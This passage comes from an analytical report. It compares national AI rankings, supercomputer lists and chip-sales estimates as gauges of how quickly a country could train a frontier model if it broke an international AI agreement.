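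Many of these sources are Western websites. Mousavizadeh acknowledged in 2021 that the talent data were less comprehensive for China, India and Russia, and said Tortoise had added enrolments on Coursera, an American online course site, to fill the gaps. In 2024 China still scored only 26 for talent, behind Germany (35), the United Kingdom (32) and Israel (27). That score is hard to believe, because one Chinese company, Alibaba, is among the world's three most prolific producers of notable models.

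Other sub-pillars offer some of the better evidence about who could manage a large training run. The research score reflects the large models a country's developers build, and the development score covers open-source models, which anyone can download. But a company that keeps its models private may be just as good at training them. The United Kingdom, home of DeepMind, scored 12 for development in 2024, while France scored 31 and South Korea 37. According to the briefing from ictt.by, France had overtaken the United Kingdom in open models. That helps explain the gap between their scores but gives little indication of which country could train a frontier model sooner.

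### Scale and intensity

Scale is a country's absolute AI capacity, and intensity is its capacity relative to its population or economy. The 2019 headline ranking showed absolute capacity, and Tortoise presented intensity separately. Later editions combine the two in the final score. Mousavizadeh said that intensity measures favour small countries, and he attributed Israel's rise in part to these measures and to a change in how Tortoise counted developers. Israel then had three AI start-ups for every 100,000 people, six times the American rate.

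The table gives the 2024 scores.

| Country | Total | Scale | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 100 | 73 |
| China | 54 | 57 | 33 |
| Singapore | 32 | 16 | 100 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 24 | 49 |
| France | 28 | 23 | 47 |
| South Korea | 27 | 22 | 46 |
| Germany | 27 | 23 | 39 |
| Canada | 26 | 20 | 49 |
| Israel | 26 | 14 | 74 |

These figures fit a mix of about five parts scale to one part intensity:

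total ≈ (5 × scale + intensity) ÷ 6, rescaled so that the United States gets 100

This weighting is an estimate from the scores, not Tortoise's own formula, but it gives totals within about 1.5 points of the published ones for all nine countries. Intensity counts for one part in six, yet it supplies more than half of Singapore's total because Singapore scores 100 for intensity and 16 for scale. On scale alone, Singapore would drop from third to eighth of the nine, ahead only of Israel.

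Rewarding intensity makes sense in an index for governments. A finance minister in Singapore can't make the country larger, but can raise the share of the economy that goes into AI research, which in 2023 was 18 times the American share, according to Upadhyay. For judging breakout capacity, intensity is a distraction, as is Stanford's per-person ranking. The index has a separate scale score, so readers can ignore intensity, which is an advantage over a single total. However, the scale score still includes papers and start-ups as well as computing power.

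### Missing figures and secret spending

About 4.5% of the values in the first edition were missing. Mousavizadeh set out four rules for filling the gaps in Zicari's 2020 interview:

- Tortoise enters zero where that is the logical value. If a country has no figure for Kaggle Grandmasters, the site's highest rank, it has most likely never had one.
- It uses the mean or median of the other countries for quantities that don't depend on population or GDP.
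- It carries forward the last known value when only figures from earlier years exist.
- It predicts the value with a statistical model when the quantity has an obvious relationship with population, GDP or employment.

Using several rules for missing data makes more sense than using one for everything. Tortoise may give a country with no listed supercomputer a zero, whereas Stanford's tool appears to give it the median.

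The other rules would work badly for AI chips. Stocks are growing so fast that a year-old figure could be too low by a factor of three, and the 2023 edition accepted values from as far back as 2016. A model based on GDP would assign a large country under an export embargo about as many chips as an open economy of the same size. A state that hid its chips would create a gap in the chip data, though it is unclear whether Tortoise ever filled such a gap this way.

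Military programmes are even harder to measure, because outsiders don't know how much is missing from the public figures. By late 2019 governments had publicly earmarked more than $35 billion for AI over the following decade, and Mousavizadeh said that defence departments might have secretly allocated many billions more. Zicari raised the problem in the 2021 interview, using Russia as an example. Mousavizadeh agreed that Tortoise couldn't track such spending, but said that secret work was a small part of all AI activity and often contributed little to a country's overall progress because it was siloed. She added that technology companies outspend governments. Amazon spent about $36 billion on research and infrastructure in 2019, roughly ten times the budget of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

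This is a fair defence of an index of national AI activity. A secret cluster does little for a country's start-ups or universities, so leaving it out hardly distorts the index. But a government could use the same cluster to train a prohibited model, whether or not the rest of the economy benefited. The comparison with Amazon also concerns ordinary years. Mousavizadeh said in the same interview that states can move quickly if they have to, and the index has no indicator of how quickly.

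Mousavizadeh worried about technology firms that withhold research with large public benefits. The index uses papers and citations in its research sub-pillar, which has the largest weight of the seven, so a country's score could fall if its leading developers stopped publishing, even as they trained better models.

### How much the weights matter

Mousavizadeh acknowledged in a 2020 interview that the weights were subjective, but said Tortoise had tested them and found their effect relatively insignificant compared with that of the data. The interview includes no results from these tests, such as how many places each country moved.

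The 2024 scores allow a rough check. If all seven sub-pillars counted equally, the United States and China would remain first and second, with 100 and 59 points. The United Kingdom would overtake Singapore for third place, by 40 to 38. The next five countries, from Singapore to Canada, would be within about a point of one another, and Israel would fall to 29 points, more than seven behind Canada. Mousavizadeh's claim holds up well for the top two but not for third place, which has attracted much attention since Singapore took it from the United Kingdom in 2023.

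The check does not vary the indicators, and changing those can affect a ranking more than changing the weights, as Stanford's re-scoring of 2023 also suggests. Russia's infrastructure score in the Global AI Index fell from 64.1 in 2023 to 20 in 2024, and its rank fell from 19th to 44th. SecurityInformed reports that the index grew from 62 to 83 countries between those editions, but even if all 21 new countries ranked ahead of Russia, they would explain only 21 of the 25 places it lost. Russia is unlikely to have lost two-thirds of its hardware in little more than a year, so Tortoise probably changed what it counted or how it scaled the results. If the newer score gives more weight to AI chips, it may be the better guide to Russia's breakout capacity, in which case the 2023 rank badly misled anyone who relied on it.

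Total scores are just as hard to compare between years. Singapore ranked third in both 2023 and 2024, but its score fell by 17.7 points, to 32. That drop doesn't mean Singapore lost a third of its ability to train AI models, so points probably can't be converted into months of breakout time at a fixed rate.

### The latest edition

The Observer's latest edition ranks 93 countries on 108 indicators from 24 public and private sources, according to Taiwan News. The top ten are:

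1. United States
2. China
3. Singapore
4. United Kingdom
5. South Korea
6. France
7. Israel
8. Canada
9. Germany
10. United Arab Emirates

The first four places are the same as in 2024. The United States and China have held the top two places since the index began, with a wide gap to third place, as Raconteur notes. South Korea and France have swapped places. The United Arab Emirates has entered the top ten, and India has left it. Taiwan is 16th.

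The Observer does not appear to have published a 2026 edition by early December of that year. A search for one is likely to turn up a different Global AI Index, launched in September by WITSA (2026), an international technology industry alliance. That index scores 105 economies on 83 indicators. It also has seven pillars, which makes the two even easier to confuse.

### An old idea of competitiveness

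Tero Erkkilä, a political scientist at the University of Helsinki, argues that AI rankings carry over an older way of thinking about national success. He compared three of them, including the Global AI Index, with four established indexes of competitiveness, innovation and human capital, and traced where each got its data and concepts. In three of the older indexes, 87% of the data comes from the same ten organisations, above all the World Economic Forum, which publishes one of the three. Erkkilä finds that the AI rankings keep the older indexes' basic ideas that countries compete for talent, open themselves to people and data, and build an "innovation ecosystem" of universities and firms. This turns AI policy into an economic race and draws attention away from other options, such as global regulation.

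The Global AI Index fits the description in some ways. Its sub-pillars for talent, infrastructure, research and commercial activity could also appear in a competitiveness report, and Mousavizadeh said in 2020 that Tortoise had deliberately left out ethics to measure only capacity and activity. Puerta Pereira also lists as a weakness the index's many indicators that are not specific to AI.

But Erkkilä's own data partly support the index. Corporate sources such as LinkedIn, GitHub and the start-up database Crunchbase supplied 113 of its 158 data points, or 72%, while international organisations supplied only 10%. Those shares are almost reversed for the Global Innovation Index, one of the older rankings. Erkkilä writes that the rankings contain very little about AI itself, with the Global AI Index as the exception, and by 2024 it also covered high-end AI chips and large models. The general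 ideas are also somewhat relevant to breakout, since a frontier training run needs engineers, money and reliable infrastructure.

The older thinking is most misleading about openness. A competitive economy in this sense attracts foreign specialists, capital and technology, which are real strengths in peacetime. A state that broke an agreement on AI might lose all three within weeks. Singapore, for example, has been ranked first for openness by the World Economic Forum, and it depends on other countries for advanced AI chips. The ties that help such a country reach third place would give other governments ways to slow it down.

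## Readiness rankings from Oxford Insights and the IMF

A country can benefit from a frontier model without building one. Its hospitals and tax offices can use a model trained by an American or Chinese company if staff have the skills and the law allows it. The Government AI Readiness Index, from the British consultancy Oxford Insights, and the AI Preparedness Index, from the IMF, measure how well a country could use AI in this way. Small, rich and well-run states score well on both indexes, sometimes higher than China.

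### What Oxford Insights counts

Until 2024, Oxford Insights assessed how ready governments were to use AI in public services. For the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) widened the question to how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". They score 195 countries on 69 indicators in six pillars:

- Policy Capacity covers the government's plans for AI and the resources behind them.
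- AI Infrastructure covers computing capacity, supporting technology and data.
- Governance covers the rules that protect people's rights.
- Public Sector Adoption covers the use of AI in government and the quality of online public services.
- Development and Diffusion covers the AI industry, skilled workers and the spread of AI through the economy.
- Resilience covers preparation for social, economic, environmental and security risks.

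Of the six pillars, AI Infrastructure comes closest to measuring breakout capacity. A country scores well on it if the government and others can rely on enough computing power over the long term, and if good data moves securely within the country and across its borders. The published scores are consistent with weights of 25% each for AI Infrastructure and Development and Diffusion, 15% each for Governance and Public Sector Adoption, and 10% each for the other two. Infrastructure therefore seems to count for more in this index than in Stanford's or the Observer's.

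But the infrastructure scores do not closely track how much hardware a country has. France scores 76 and the United States 92, although France has received at most about a quarter as much AI computing power. Nauru, a Pacific island with about 12,000 people, scores 42, slightly more than Nigeria. That is about 45% of the American score, but Nauru's computing power is a far smaller share of America's, so data and general technology must explain much of its score.

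Hardware probably mattered even less in the 2024 edition, which gave equal weight to its pillars, to the dimensions within each pillar and to the indicators within each dimension. Under the structure that Puerta Pereira lists, supercomputers had an effective weight of 2.2%, compared with 5.6% for the gender gap in internet access and 8.3% for the existence of a national AI strategy. The gender gap does not affect how long a training run takes, but it makes sense in an index of public services because a system trained on data mostly from men may serve women badly.

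### What the IMF counts

The IMF index covers 174 economies and describes their position in 2023. The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, a note on the method, sets out four dimensions:

- Digital infrastructure includes internet access, phone lines, secure servers and the reliability of the post.
- Human capital and labour market policies include schooling, digital skills, flexible wages and social protection.
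- Innovation and economic integration include research spending, credit, tariffs and the free movement of capital and people.
- Regulation and ethics include how well the law adapts to digital businesses and how effective and accountable the government is.

The IMF puts each indicator on a scale from 0 to 1 using min-max normalisation, averages the indicators in each dimension, and then takes a simple average of the four dimensions:

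index score = (digital infrastructure + human capital + innovation + legal frameworks) ÷ 4

The innovation dimension has six indicators, so each has an effective weight of about 4.2%. One combines scientific papers and patents on frontier technologies, including AI, and has the same weight as the indicator for average tariffs. The index has no measure of chips, data centres or electricity supply.

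These choices suit the IMF's purpose. Melina (2024), in *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge*, estimates that AI could endanger 33% of jobs in advanced economies and 18% in low-income countries. Melina recommends stronger safety nets and training for advanced economies, and investment in digital infrastructure and training for low-income countries. A finance ministry deciding between those policies needs to know how many people have internet access or social protection. The method note says that the index measures preparedness to adopt AI, not leadership in inventing it. It also advises against using the index to rank countries, because several indicators rest on people's perceptions.

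### How the United States, China and small rich states score

The table combines the corrected 2025 results from Oxford Insights with the IMF scores listed in *Beyond the AI Divide* (Mandon, 2025). The Oxford Insights totals for Singapore, China, Denmark and the United Arab Emirates are calculated from their pillar scores, using the weights above.

| Country | Oxford Insights rank | Oxford Insights score | AI Infrastructure | Public Sector Adoption | IMF score |
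|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st | 88.4 | 91.8 | 92.9 | 0.771 |
| Singapore | 7th | 76.4 | 74.5 | 92.5 | 0.801 |
| China | 8th | 76.3 | 78.4 | 49.0 | 0.635 |
| Denmark | 11th | 74.7 | 59.5 | 85.3 | 0.779 |
| United Arab Emirates | 19th | 69.9 | 73.8 | 97.3 | 0.628 |
| Estonia | 21st | 69.6 | 54.3 | 99.6 | 0.760 |

China ranks second in the world on both AI Infrastructure and Development and Diffusion, the two Oxford Insights pillars most relevant to building models. Its score on Public Sector Adoption is the main thing lowering its total. If China matched Singapore on that pillar, its total would rise to 82.8 and it would move up six places to second overall. The pillar covers how the government uses AI and provides services online, neither of which would affect a training run.

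China does even worse in the IMF's index, where it ranks 31st, according to IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*. Portugal and Lithuania both score higher. Mandon, an economist at the World Bank, thinks the innovation dimension may underestimate China because tariffs, other trade barriers and restrictions on the movement of capital and workers lower its score. A country can have all of these and still develop technology very well.

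Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, is only 0.011 behind the United States on the IMF's scale. It has an excellent digital government, so its companies and public services may well be able to adopt AI quickly. But if the score measured breakout capacity, Estonia would be able to train a frontier model almost as fast as the United States and much faster than China.

The index also closely tracks general economic development. Mandon compared the scores of 125 countries with a measure of economic complexity, meaning how varied and sophisticated their exports and research are. That measure accounted for 79% of the variation in the scores. Of the 67 historical, political and economic variables Mandon also tested, life expectancy in 1960 was the most reliable predictor of a country's score. Healthier and richer countries are probably better prepared to use AI, but such close links limit how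 well the index can identify the few states that have large AI clusters.

Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, found a correlation of 0.93 between the IMF's index and an earlier edition of the Oxford Insights index, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. The correlation between the IMF's index and Stanford's was only 0.32. Stanford's index covers just 36 countries, most of them fairly rich, and a narrower range of countries tends to weaken a correlation. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that readiness to use AI differs from activity in AI.

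### China's 20th place in 2019

Oxford Insights ranked China 20th of 194 in 2019, with 7.370 points. Singapore came first with 9.186 and the United States fourth with 8.804. *Government Artificial Intelligence Readiness Index 2019* (Miller and Stirling, 2019) attributed China's position largely to missing data. China did not appear in the Open Data Index, which assesses how much data governments publish, and Miller and Stirling did not estimate missing values. They thought China belonged at or very near the top because its government already used AI widely in public services.

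This gap alone does not seem to explain China's rank. The index summed 11 indicators, each scored from 0 to 1. A perfect open data score would have raised China's total to 8.370, enough for 11th place, so other gaps or weak results must also have kept it from the top.

Miller and Stirling left gaps empty because they thought the absence of data was itself revealing, and a government that publishes little does make it harder for others to build services with its data. But the rule works badly for judging breakout. Stanford's medians move a secretive state towards the middle of the table and this rule moves it towards the bottom, regardless of the state's actual computing power.

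Iida and colleagues write that China's position in Oxford Insights' 2025 edition "likely understates its true capabilities", because its government discloses little and its technology companies work largely outside Western platforms. China rose from 23rd to eighth in that edition, but Oxford Insights had also changed its question and indicators, so it is unclear how much of the rise reflects changes in China.

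Two versions of the 2025 results are also still in circulation. Oxford Insights published the first in December 2025 and replaced it a month later because it contained incorrect scores. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reports that China originally ranked sixth with 75.55 points. In the corrected version, China ranks eighth with slightly more points. Credit Libanais reports that the United Kingdom was second in the first version. It is now third, behind France.

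### Which components matter for a training run

The next table sorts some of the components by their relevance to a training run. The Oxford Insights entries for the gender gap and research spending come from the 2024 edition.

| Component | Index | Relevance to a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the post | IMF | None |
| Gender gap in internet access | Oxford Insights | None |
| Social protection | IMF | None |
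| Online government services | Both | None |
| Science and engineering graduates | IMF | Indirect, since some could join a training team |
| Research spending | Both | Indirect, since it helps to sustain technical expertise |
| Government effectiveness | Both | Indirect, since a capable state could organise a large project faster |
| Computing capacity | Oxford Insights | Direct |

Even the indirect components are hard to use for judging breakout because the IMF adjusts most of them for a country's size, a drawback they share with Stanford's per-person ranking. For example, the IMF counts science and engineering graduates as a share of all graduates, so Estonia can match a country with a hundred times as many engineers.

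Good government could matter more than it first appears, because a state leaving an agreement might have to requisition chips, find a site and secure electricity within weeks. An effective civil service would help with all three, but it can't make up for a lack of chips. Denmark could manage such a programme very competently and still need years for a training run that an American company could finish in months.

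### Why people cite the rankings as measures of AI strength

People use readiness rankings partly because they cover so many countries. Stanford ranks 36 countries and the Observer 93, so for about half the world's states a readiness score is one of the few AI figures available. A journalist or official who wants to compare Ghana with Bolivia can find both in the IMF's table. In *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready for Artificial Intelligence*, Vota (2026) uses the index to compare advanced economies, which average 0.68, with low-income countries, which average 0.32, and argues that many poorer countries lack the infrastructure to keep AI projects going. This is close to what the IMF set out to measure, although the scores were about three years old by then.

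The IMF's reputation also gives its index authority. Mandon preferred it to the Oxford Insights index partly because a multilateral institution faces more scrutiny than a private firm. But Mandon's paper describes its results as an assessment of "national artificial intelligence capabilities", which is much broader than preparedness to adopt AI. Someone who read only the summary could easily think the scores covered the ability to build models.

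Readers could misunderstand the Oxford Insights ranking in a similar way because the report discusses AI leadership alongside its table. Iida and colleagues begin their main findings with the growing dominance of the United States and China. Elsewhere, they correctly distinguish the handful of "model makers" that can build cutting-edge AI from the "model takers" that manage its effects. But the ranking does not separate the two groups, and a model taker such as Estonia can rank close behind much larger AI producers.

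Governments have reasons to publicize a good ranking, but little reason to add that the index measures the use of AI. According to Levy Yeyati, budgets and reputations depend on these scores, and governments may publish strategies or set up showcase institutions just to raise their rank.

### The FNTV index of the AI economy

*The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index*, an opinion article in Fierce Network by the communications analyst Stephen Saunders, reverses the usual order of the two leading AI powers. This broader ranking puts China first of 24 economies with 96.0 points and the United States tenth with 88.7. South Korea, Sweden, Singapore and Finland follow China. Saunders wanted to measure how well countries turn AI into economic production, for example by using it in factories, ports and power systems.

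The index gives equal weight to six areas: governance, utilities, connectivity, AI and computing, productive use of AI, and the ability to keep systems running during a disruption. Two of these are more relevant to breakout than most of what Oxford Insights and the IMF count. Utilities include electricity and cooling, and the last area includes control over semiconductors and computing, which a state would need if other countries cut off its supplies. Saunders gives full credit only to infrastructure that is operating, half credit to projects under construction, and none to projects that have only been announced. A measure of breakout capacity would benefit from the same rule.

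The overall ranking is still a poor guide to breakout capacity. AI and computing make up only a sixth of the score, and Saunders acknowledges that American strength in frontier models and data centres is extraordinary. When he gives AI and computing much more weight, the United States rises to third.

He also tried a version that penalises a serious weakness in any one area by using a geometric mean, which multiplies the six scores and takes the sixth root. The United States stayed tenth. A geometric mean differs little from an ordinary average unless a score is very low. A country with five scores of 95 and one of 57 would get 88.7 from an ordinary average and 87.2 from a geometric one. A ranking of countries' ability to train a frontier model would need a far harsher penalty, because a country with excellent ports, factories and broadband but no large cluster of AI chips can't train one.

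## The TOP500 supercomputer list as a measure of national AI compute

In the 2024 edition of Stanford's tool, Fattorini and colleagues measured each country's computing power by the number and total speed of its machines on the TOP500, a list of the world's 500 fastest reported supercomputers. The early editions of the Global AI Index also used the list, so the supercomputer figures are a natural starting point for readers judging breakout capacity from these rankings.

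Newer editions may rely on the list less. Stanford may have dropped one or both indicators when it shortened its index in 2025, and by 2024 the Global AI Index also counted access to high-end AI chips. The list's weaknesses certainly affect Stanford's 2024 ranking, but they affect later rankings only to the extent that those rankings still use the list.

### How the list works

A small group of computer scientists has published the list every June and November since 1993. The owner or manufacturer of a machine runs a standard test called High Performance Linpack (HPL) and submits the result. The machine has to solve a very large set of linear equations, with as many unknowns as equations. Solving n equations takes about ⅔n³ arithmetic operations, which gives the machine's measured speed, called Rmax:

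Rmax ≈ ⅔ × n³ ÷ time taken

Solving a set of 10 million equations takes about 6.7×10^20 operations, so a machine that finishes in 11 minutes runs at about 10^18 operations a second, or one exaflop. Owners choose the problem size and usually pick the one that gives their machine the best result. The measured speed, Rmax, is always below the theoretical top speed. El Capitan, an American government machine used for nuclear weapons research, reaches 64% of its top speed on the test.

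The TOP500 test has two advantages over most inputs to AI rankings. It measures a working machine rather than a planned data centre that may never be built. It also requires the whole machine to work on one problem, so a high score is evidence that the owner can make tens of thousands of processors work together, which a training run also requires.

### 64-bit arithmetic and AI training

HPL requires 64-bit arithmetic, which represents each number to about 16 significant digits. Scientists need this precision to simulate the climate or a nuclear explosion, where small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Neural networks can be trained with much less precision, and Stanford HAI notes that 16-bit formats have become standard in many training settings. A 16-bit number takes a quarter of the memory of a 64-bit number, and chip designers can fit far more 16-bit arithmetic units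 on the same chip.

The organisers also publish results for a second test, HPL-MxP, which does most of its calculations in lower precision and then corrects the answer until it is as accurate as one computed in 64-bit precision. The test uses the same parts of a chip as AI training, though it is not AI training itself. The table compares results on the two tests, taken from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), the organisers' summary of the June list.

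| Machine | Country | 64-bit speed (exaflops) | TOP500 rank | Mixed-precision speed (exaflops) | Mixed-precision rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | China | 2.198 | 1st | 7.92 | 4th |
| El Capitan | United States | 1.809 | 2nd | 16.7 | 1st |
| Frontier | United States | 1.353 | 3rd | 11.4 | 3rd |
| Aurora | United States | 1.012 | 4th | 11.6 | 2nd |
| JUPITER Booster | Germany | 1.000 | 5th | 7.92 | 5th |
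| CHIE-4 | Japan | 0.135 | 21st | 3.3 | 7th |

LineShine, in Shenzhen, is 16 times as fast as CHIE-4 on the 64-bit test but only 2.4 times as fast in mixed precision. Its lead shrinks because the two machines use different kinds of chips. TechSpot reports that LineShine uses only general-purpose processors, with no graphics chips or other accelerators. CHIE-4, which belongs to the Japanese company SoftBank, runs on Nvidia's B200, a chip designed for AI.

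Newer AI chips can even score lower on the list than older ones. Judging by its core count, CHIE-4 has about 4,100 B200s, each performing about 33 trillion 64-bit operations a second. JUPITER has about 23,500 chips of the older H100 generation, each performing 42 trillion. But in mixed precision, the B200 is about 2.4 times as fast as the older chip. A country that replaced all its H100s with the same number of B200s would more than double its capacity for AI training, but its TOP500 performance would probably fall.

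The mixed-precision result also gives a rough idea of LineShine's breakout capacity. It matches JUPITER's, so LineShine is equivalent to about 23,500 H100s on this kind of work, although it draws 42 megawatts to JUPITER's 16. At 40% utilisation, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 20 months on 23,500 H100-equivalents, compared with under five months on 100,000. LineShine would probably be slower, because most training software is written for AI chips. The fastest supercomputer on the list would therefore be a rather poor machine for training a frontier model.

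### The missing company clusters

Most large cloud companies don't submit their AI machines, according to Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026). They have little reason to, because a full test run takes a cluster away from paying customers and publishing the result reveals the cluster's size to competitors. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy specialist at the University of California, told Reuters that LineShine would not be in the top five if these companies took part. Reuters also cites a 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders, Robi Rahman and Lennart Heim, which found that xAI's Colossus cluster was probably already more powerful than El Capitan.

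The cluster that trained GPT-6 Astra is an even clearer case. It would probably rank first, even on a test that undervalues its chips, but it is not among the ten leading machines. TOP500 (2026) says those ten did not change between June and November. The cluster has at least 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, which contain the same generation of processor as CHIE-4. If each one performed as well on the 64-bit test as SoftBank's do, the cluster would reach about 3.3 exaflops, 50% more than LineShine.

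Microsoft is a partial exception. Its Eagle machine, with 14,400 H100s, has been on the list since 2023 and is now seventh. Its speed can also be used to estimate how much of the world's AI computing power the list covers. Eagle reaches 0.561 exaflops, or 39 trillion operations a second per H100. The 500 machines on the November list together reach 19.57 exaflops, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), a Russian report on that edition. At Eagle's rate, that equals about 500,000 H100s.

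The whole TOP500 therefore comes to about 3% of the world's estimated 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of today's stock. This conversion is crude, because it greatly overstates LineShine's AI capacity and understates CHIE-4's. But even if the true share were three times as high, the list would still omit more than 90% of the world's AI computing power.

The list also omits company machines more often than public ones. Government laboratories and universities submit their machines because a high rank brings prestige and helps to justify public spending. Companies own most AI clusters, and the largest companies are American, so the list understates American compute more than that of countries whose best machines belong to public institutes.

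### China's submissions

China had 227 machines on the list in November 2019, almost twice as many as the United States. Its share of the list's total performance was 31.9%, compared with 37.8% for the United States, CDRinfo reported. The number of Chinese machines fell to 173 by November 2021 and 104 by November 2023. In November 2026 it was 18, which put China seventh by number of machines, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

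The number of Chinese supercomputers on the list fell by 200 in those years, but China did not dismantle that many. The speed needed for 500th place rises with every edition, so older machines eventually drop off, and a country's count falls if it does not submit new ones. Reuters dates the end of Chinese submissions to 2023, after several years of American export controls on chips, but the count began to fall in 2020, so submissions had probably slowed by then. Some of China's fastest computers were never on the list. OceanLight, in Qingdao, reached an exaflop in 2021, but its operators did not submit it, and the American machine Frontier became the first listed exascale computer a year later.

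LineShine's arrival in June 2026 shows how much a single submission can matter. LineShine supplies 2,198 of the 2,357 petaflops China has on the list. China's share of the list's total is 12.0%, and would be 0.9% without LineShine. Stanford's formula for the speed indicator would give China about 32 points out of 100 on the November figures, or about 2 if the Shenzhen centre had not submitted its result. China's score for the number of machines would be about 11 either way. The two indicators together make up 8.8% of Stanford's 2024 index, so the effect on the total would be small, but China has the same amount of hardware whether or not anyone submits a result.

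The decision to submit can also be political. Addison Snell, who runs the supercomputing research firm Intersect360, told Reuters that the surprise was China's wish for recognition, not the machine's speed. Goodrich thinks China hopes to persuade other countries that export controls don't work. A government planning to break an agreement would have the opposite motive and would keep its best machines off the list.

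The American share of the list's performance is 37.8% today, the same as in 2019. The share barely changed while American companies built the world's largest AI clusters, so it does not track AI capacity.

### Counting AI chips

Epoch AI measures compute more directly by estimating how many AI chips manufacturers have sold. It uses the companies' revenue, financial disclosures and analysts' reports, then converts the different chip models into H100-equivalents. The figures Stanford HAI publishes from this work cover chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The count includes chips in clusters that owners haven't disclosed, because the seller still reports the income.

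*The Epoch Brief* puts the American share of AI computing power delivered since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, which leaves about 18% for all other countries combined.

Epoch AI also estimates that five very large American cloud and internet companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026). This is close to the American share of deliveries but measures something different, because the five companies run data centres in many countries and other American companies, such as xAI, have large clusters of their own. For breakout, location probably matters more than ownership at first, since a government can send police or soldiers to a data centre on its territory but not to one abroad. A company might still be able to disable its chips from its headquarters, which matters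 for clusters in the Gulf.

These estimates have gaps too. Stanford HAI's data for Nvidia and Google begin in 2022, and its data for the other three designers begin in 2024. The missing early years matter little, because all the chips counted up to the end of 2022 make up less than 2% of the total at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI also cautions that the estimates reflect broad trends rather than exact counts.

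Recent sales are a larger source of error. The estimated stock grew by about 31% in each of the two middle quarters of 2025 but only 3% in the last quarter, which suggests that some sales figures for that quarter had not yet come in. If the stock actually grew by 30%, it reached about 21.5 million H100-equivalents, and the published 17.1 million would cover roughly 80% of it, still far more than the TOP500's 3%.

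The count also leaves out smaller designers. The November TOP500 includes a new machine from the state-owned company China Telecom with accelerators from MetaX, a Chinese firm that is not among the five. In this case the TOP500 lists Chinese AI hardware that the sales data omit. Chips from such firms are probably a small part of the world's stock today, but they would matter much more in a breakout, when China might be unable to buy any others.

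### Data centres and cloud regions

Data centre counts are easier to obtain than chip counts but much less informative. Stanford HAI takes its figures from Cloudscene, a commercial directory of data centres. Among the 15 countries with the most data centres, the United States has 57% of the total. Germany follows with 529, the United Kingdom with 523 and China with 449, which is less than 5% of the total.

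Stanford HAI warns that these counts ignore the size of the facilities, and the order below the United States looks wrong for AI. China received about 10% of the world's AI computing power. To be ahead of China, Germany would have needed more than half of what went to all countries other than the United States and China.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, worked with Oxford University Innovation on a way to find out where cloud customers can rent AI chips. Its software queries the public interfaces of seven cloud providers: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, the Swiss company Exoscale, and China's Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. For each "availability zone", which may contain one or more data centres, it records the types of chip on offer. The OECD then sorts the chips into four tiers:

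- Tier 1 chips can train AI models. They include Nvidia's A100, H100 and B200.
- Tier 2 chips can fine-tune an existing model and run it.
- Tier 3 chips can only run models.
- Tier 4 chips are unsuitable for AI.

The method assigns each zone the tier of its best chip, then counts the zones in each country and gives the share of them in each tier. It doesn't measure a country's share of the world's AI computing power, because cloud providers don't reveal through these interfaces how many chips they have. A zone with eight A100s and a zone with 50,000 B200s are both in tier 1.

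The data cover only compute that the public can rent. OpenAI's training cluster would not show up if the company kept it for its own use, and the OECD has yet to add some important providers, including Huawei, Oracle and the AI cloud company CoreWeave. The method suits its purpose well, since a start-up or university in Kenya needs to know whether it can rent a suitable chip nearby. For assessing breakout capacity, it can help identify countries where the seven providers offer no training chips, but it can't distinguish among the countries where they do.

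### National shares side by side

The next table compares the November 2026 TOP500 with the direct counts. The ranges for Germany and Italy are estimates. Each lower end adds the results of the country's largest machines to the minimum speed that each of its other listed machines must have. The upper end is Japan's share, because only the United States and China have more listed performance than Japan. The British figure is a minimum, calculated in the same way as the lower ends.

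| Country | TOP500 machines | Share of TOP500 performance | Share of AI computing power delivered since 2022 | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 163 | 37.8% | 72% | 5,427 |
| China | 18 | 12.0% | about 10% | 449 |
| Japan | 46 | 8.1% | part of the remaining 18% | 222 |
| Italy | 20 | 7–8% | part of the remaining 18% | 168 |
| Germany | 47 | 6–8% | part of the remaining 18% | 529 |
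| United Kingdom | 13 | at least 1.3% | part of the remaining 18% | 523 |

The United States comes first in every column, but the size of its lead varies widely. It has about three times China's TOP500 performance and about seven times its AI computing power. A training run that takes the United States two months could take China 14 with a seventh of the chips, so a reader who relied on the TOP500 would badly underestimate how much longer China would need.

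China's rank depends on the measure. It is second by performance and almost certainly second by AI computing power, but it is behind Germany, Japan and Italy by number of machines, and behind Germany and the United Kingdom by number of data centres. Before June 2026 it would have ranked far lower by performance too.

Countries other than the United States and China have half of the TOP500's performance but only 18% of the AI computing power. Japan, Germany and Italy alone have at least 20% of the list's performance, more than that 18%, so at least one of them must have a smaller share of AI computing power than of TOP500 performance. Italy is a likely candidate. Eni, an Italian energy company, owns two of the ten fastest machines, which account for most of Italy's listed performance. They use AMD accelerators that can train AI models, but they contain only a few tens of thousands of chips.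 Most American clusters of that size are not on the list, so they don't count toward the American share.

### Secret and dispersed chips

The TOP500 can be partly defended on the grounds that the direct counts are also incomplete and that a measured result is more solid than an inference from sales. Nobody has to trust an analyst to believe that LineShine exists and works, for example. But the two approaches perform very differently in the cases that matter most to a treaty inspector.

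Suppose a government hides a cluster of 300,000 H100-equivalents. The TOP500 would not include it, so no country's share of the list would change. If a foreign company made the chips, the sales data would still include them and the world total would be about right, but analysts would have assigned them to the recorded buyer's country, as can happen with smuggled chips. If the government made the chips itself, analysts might miss them completely.

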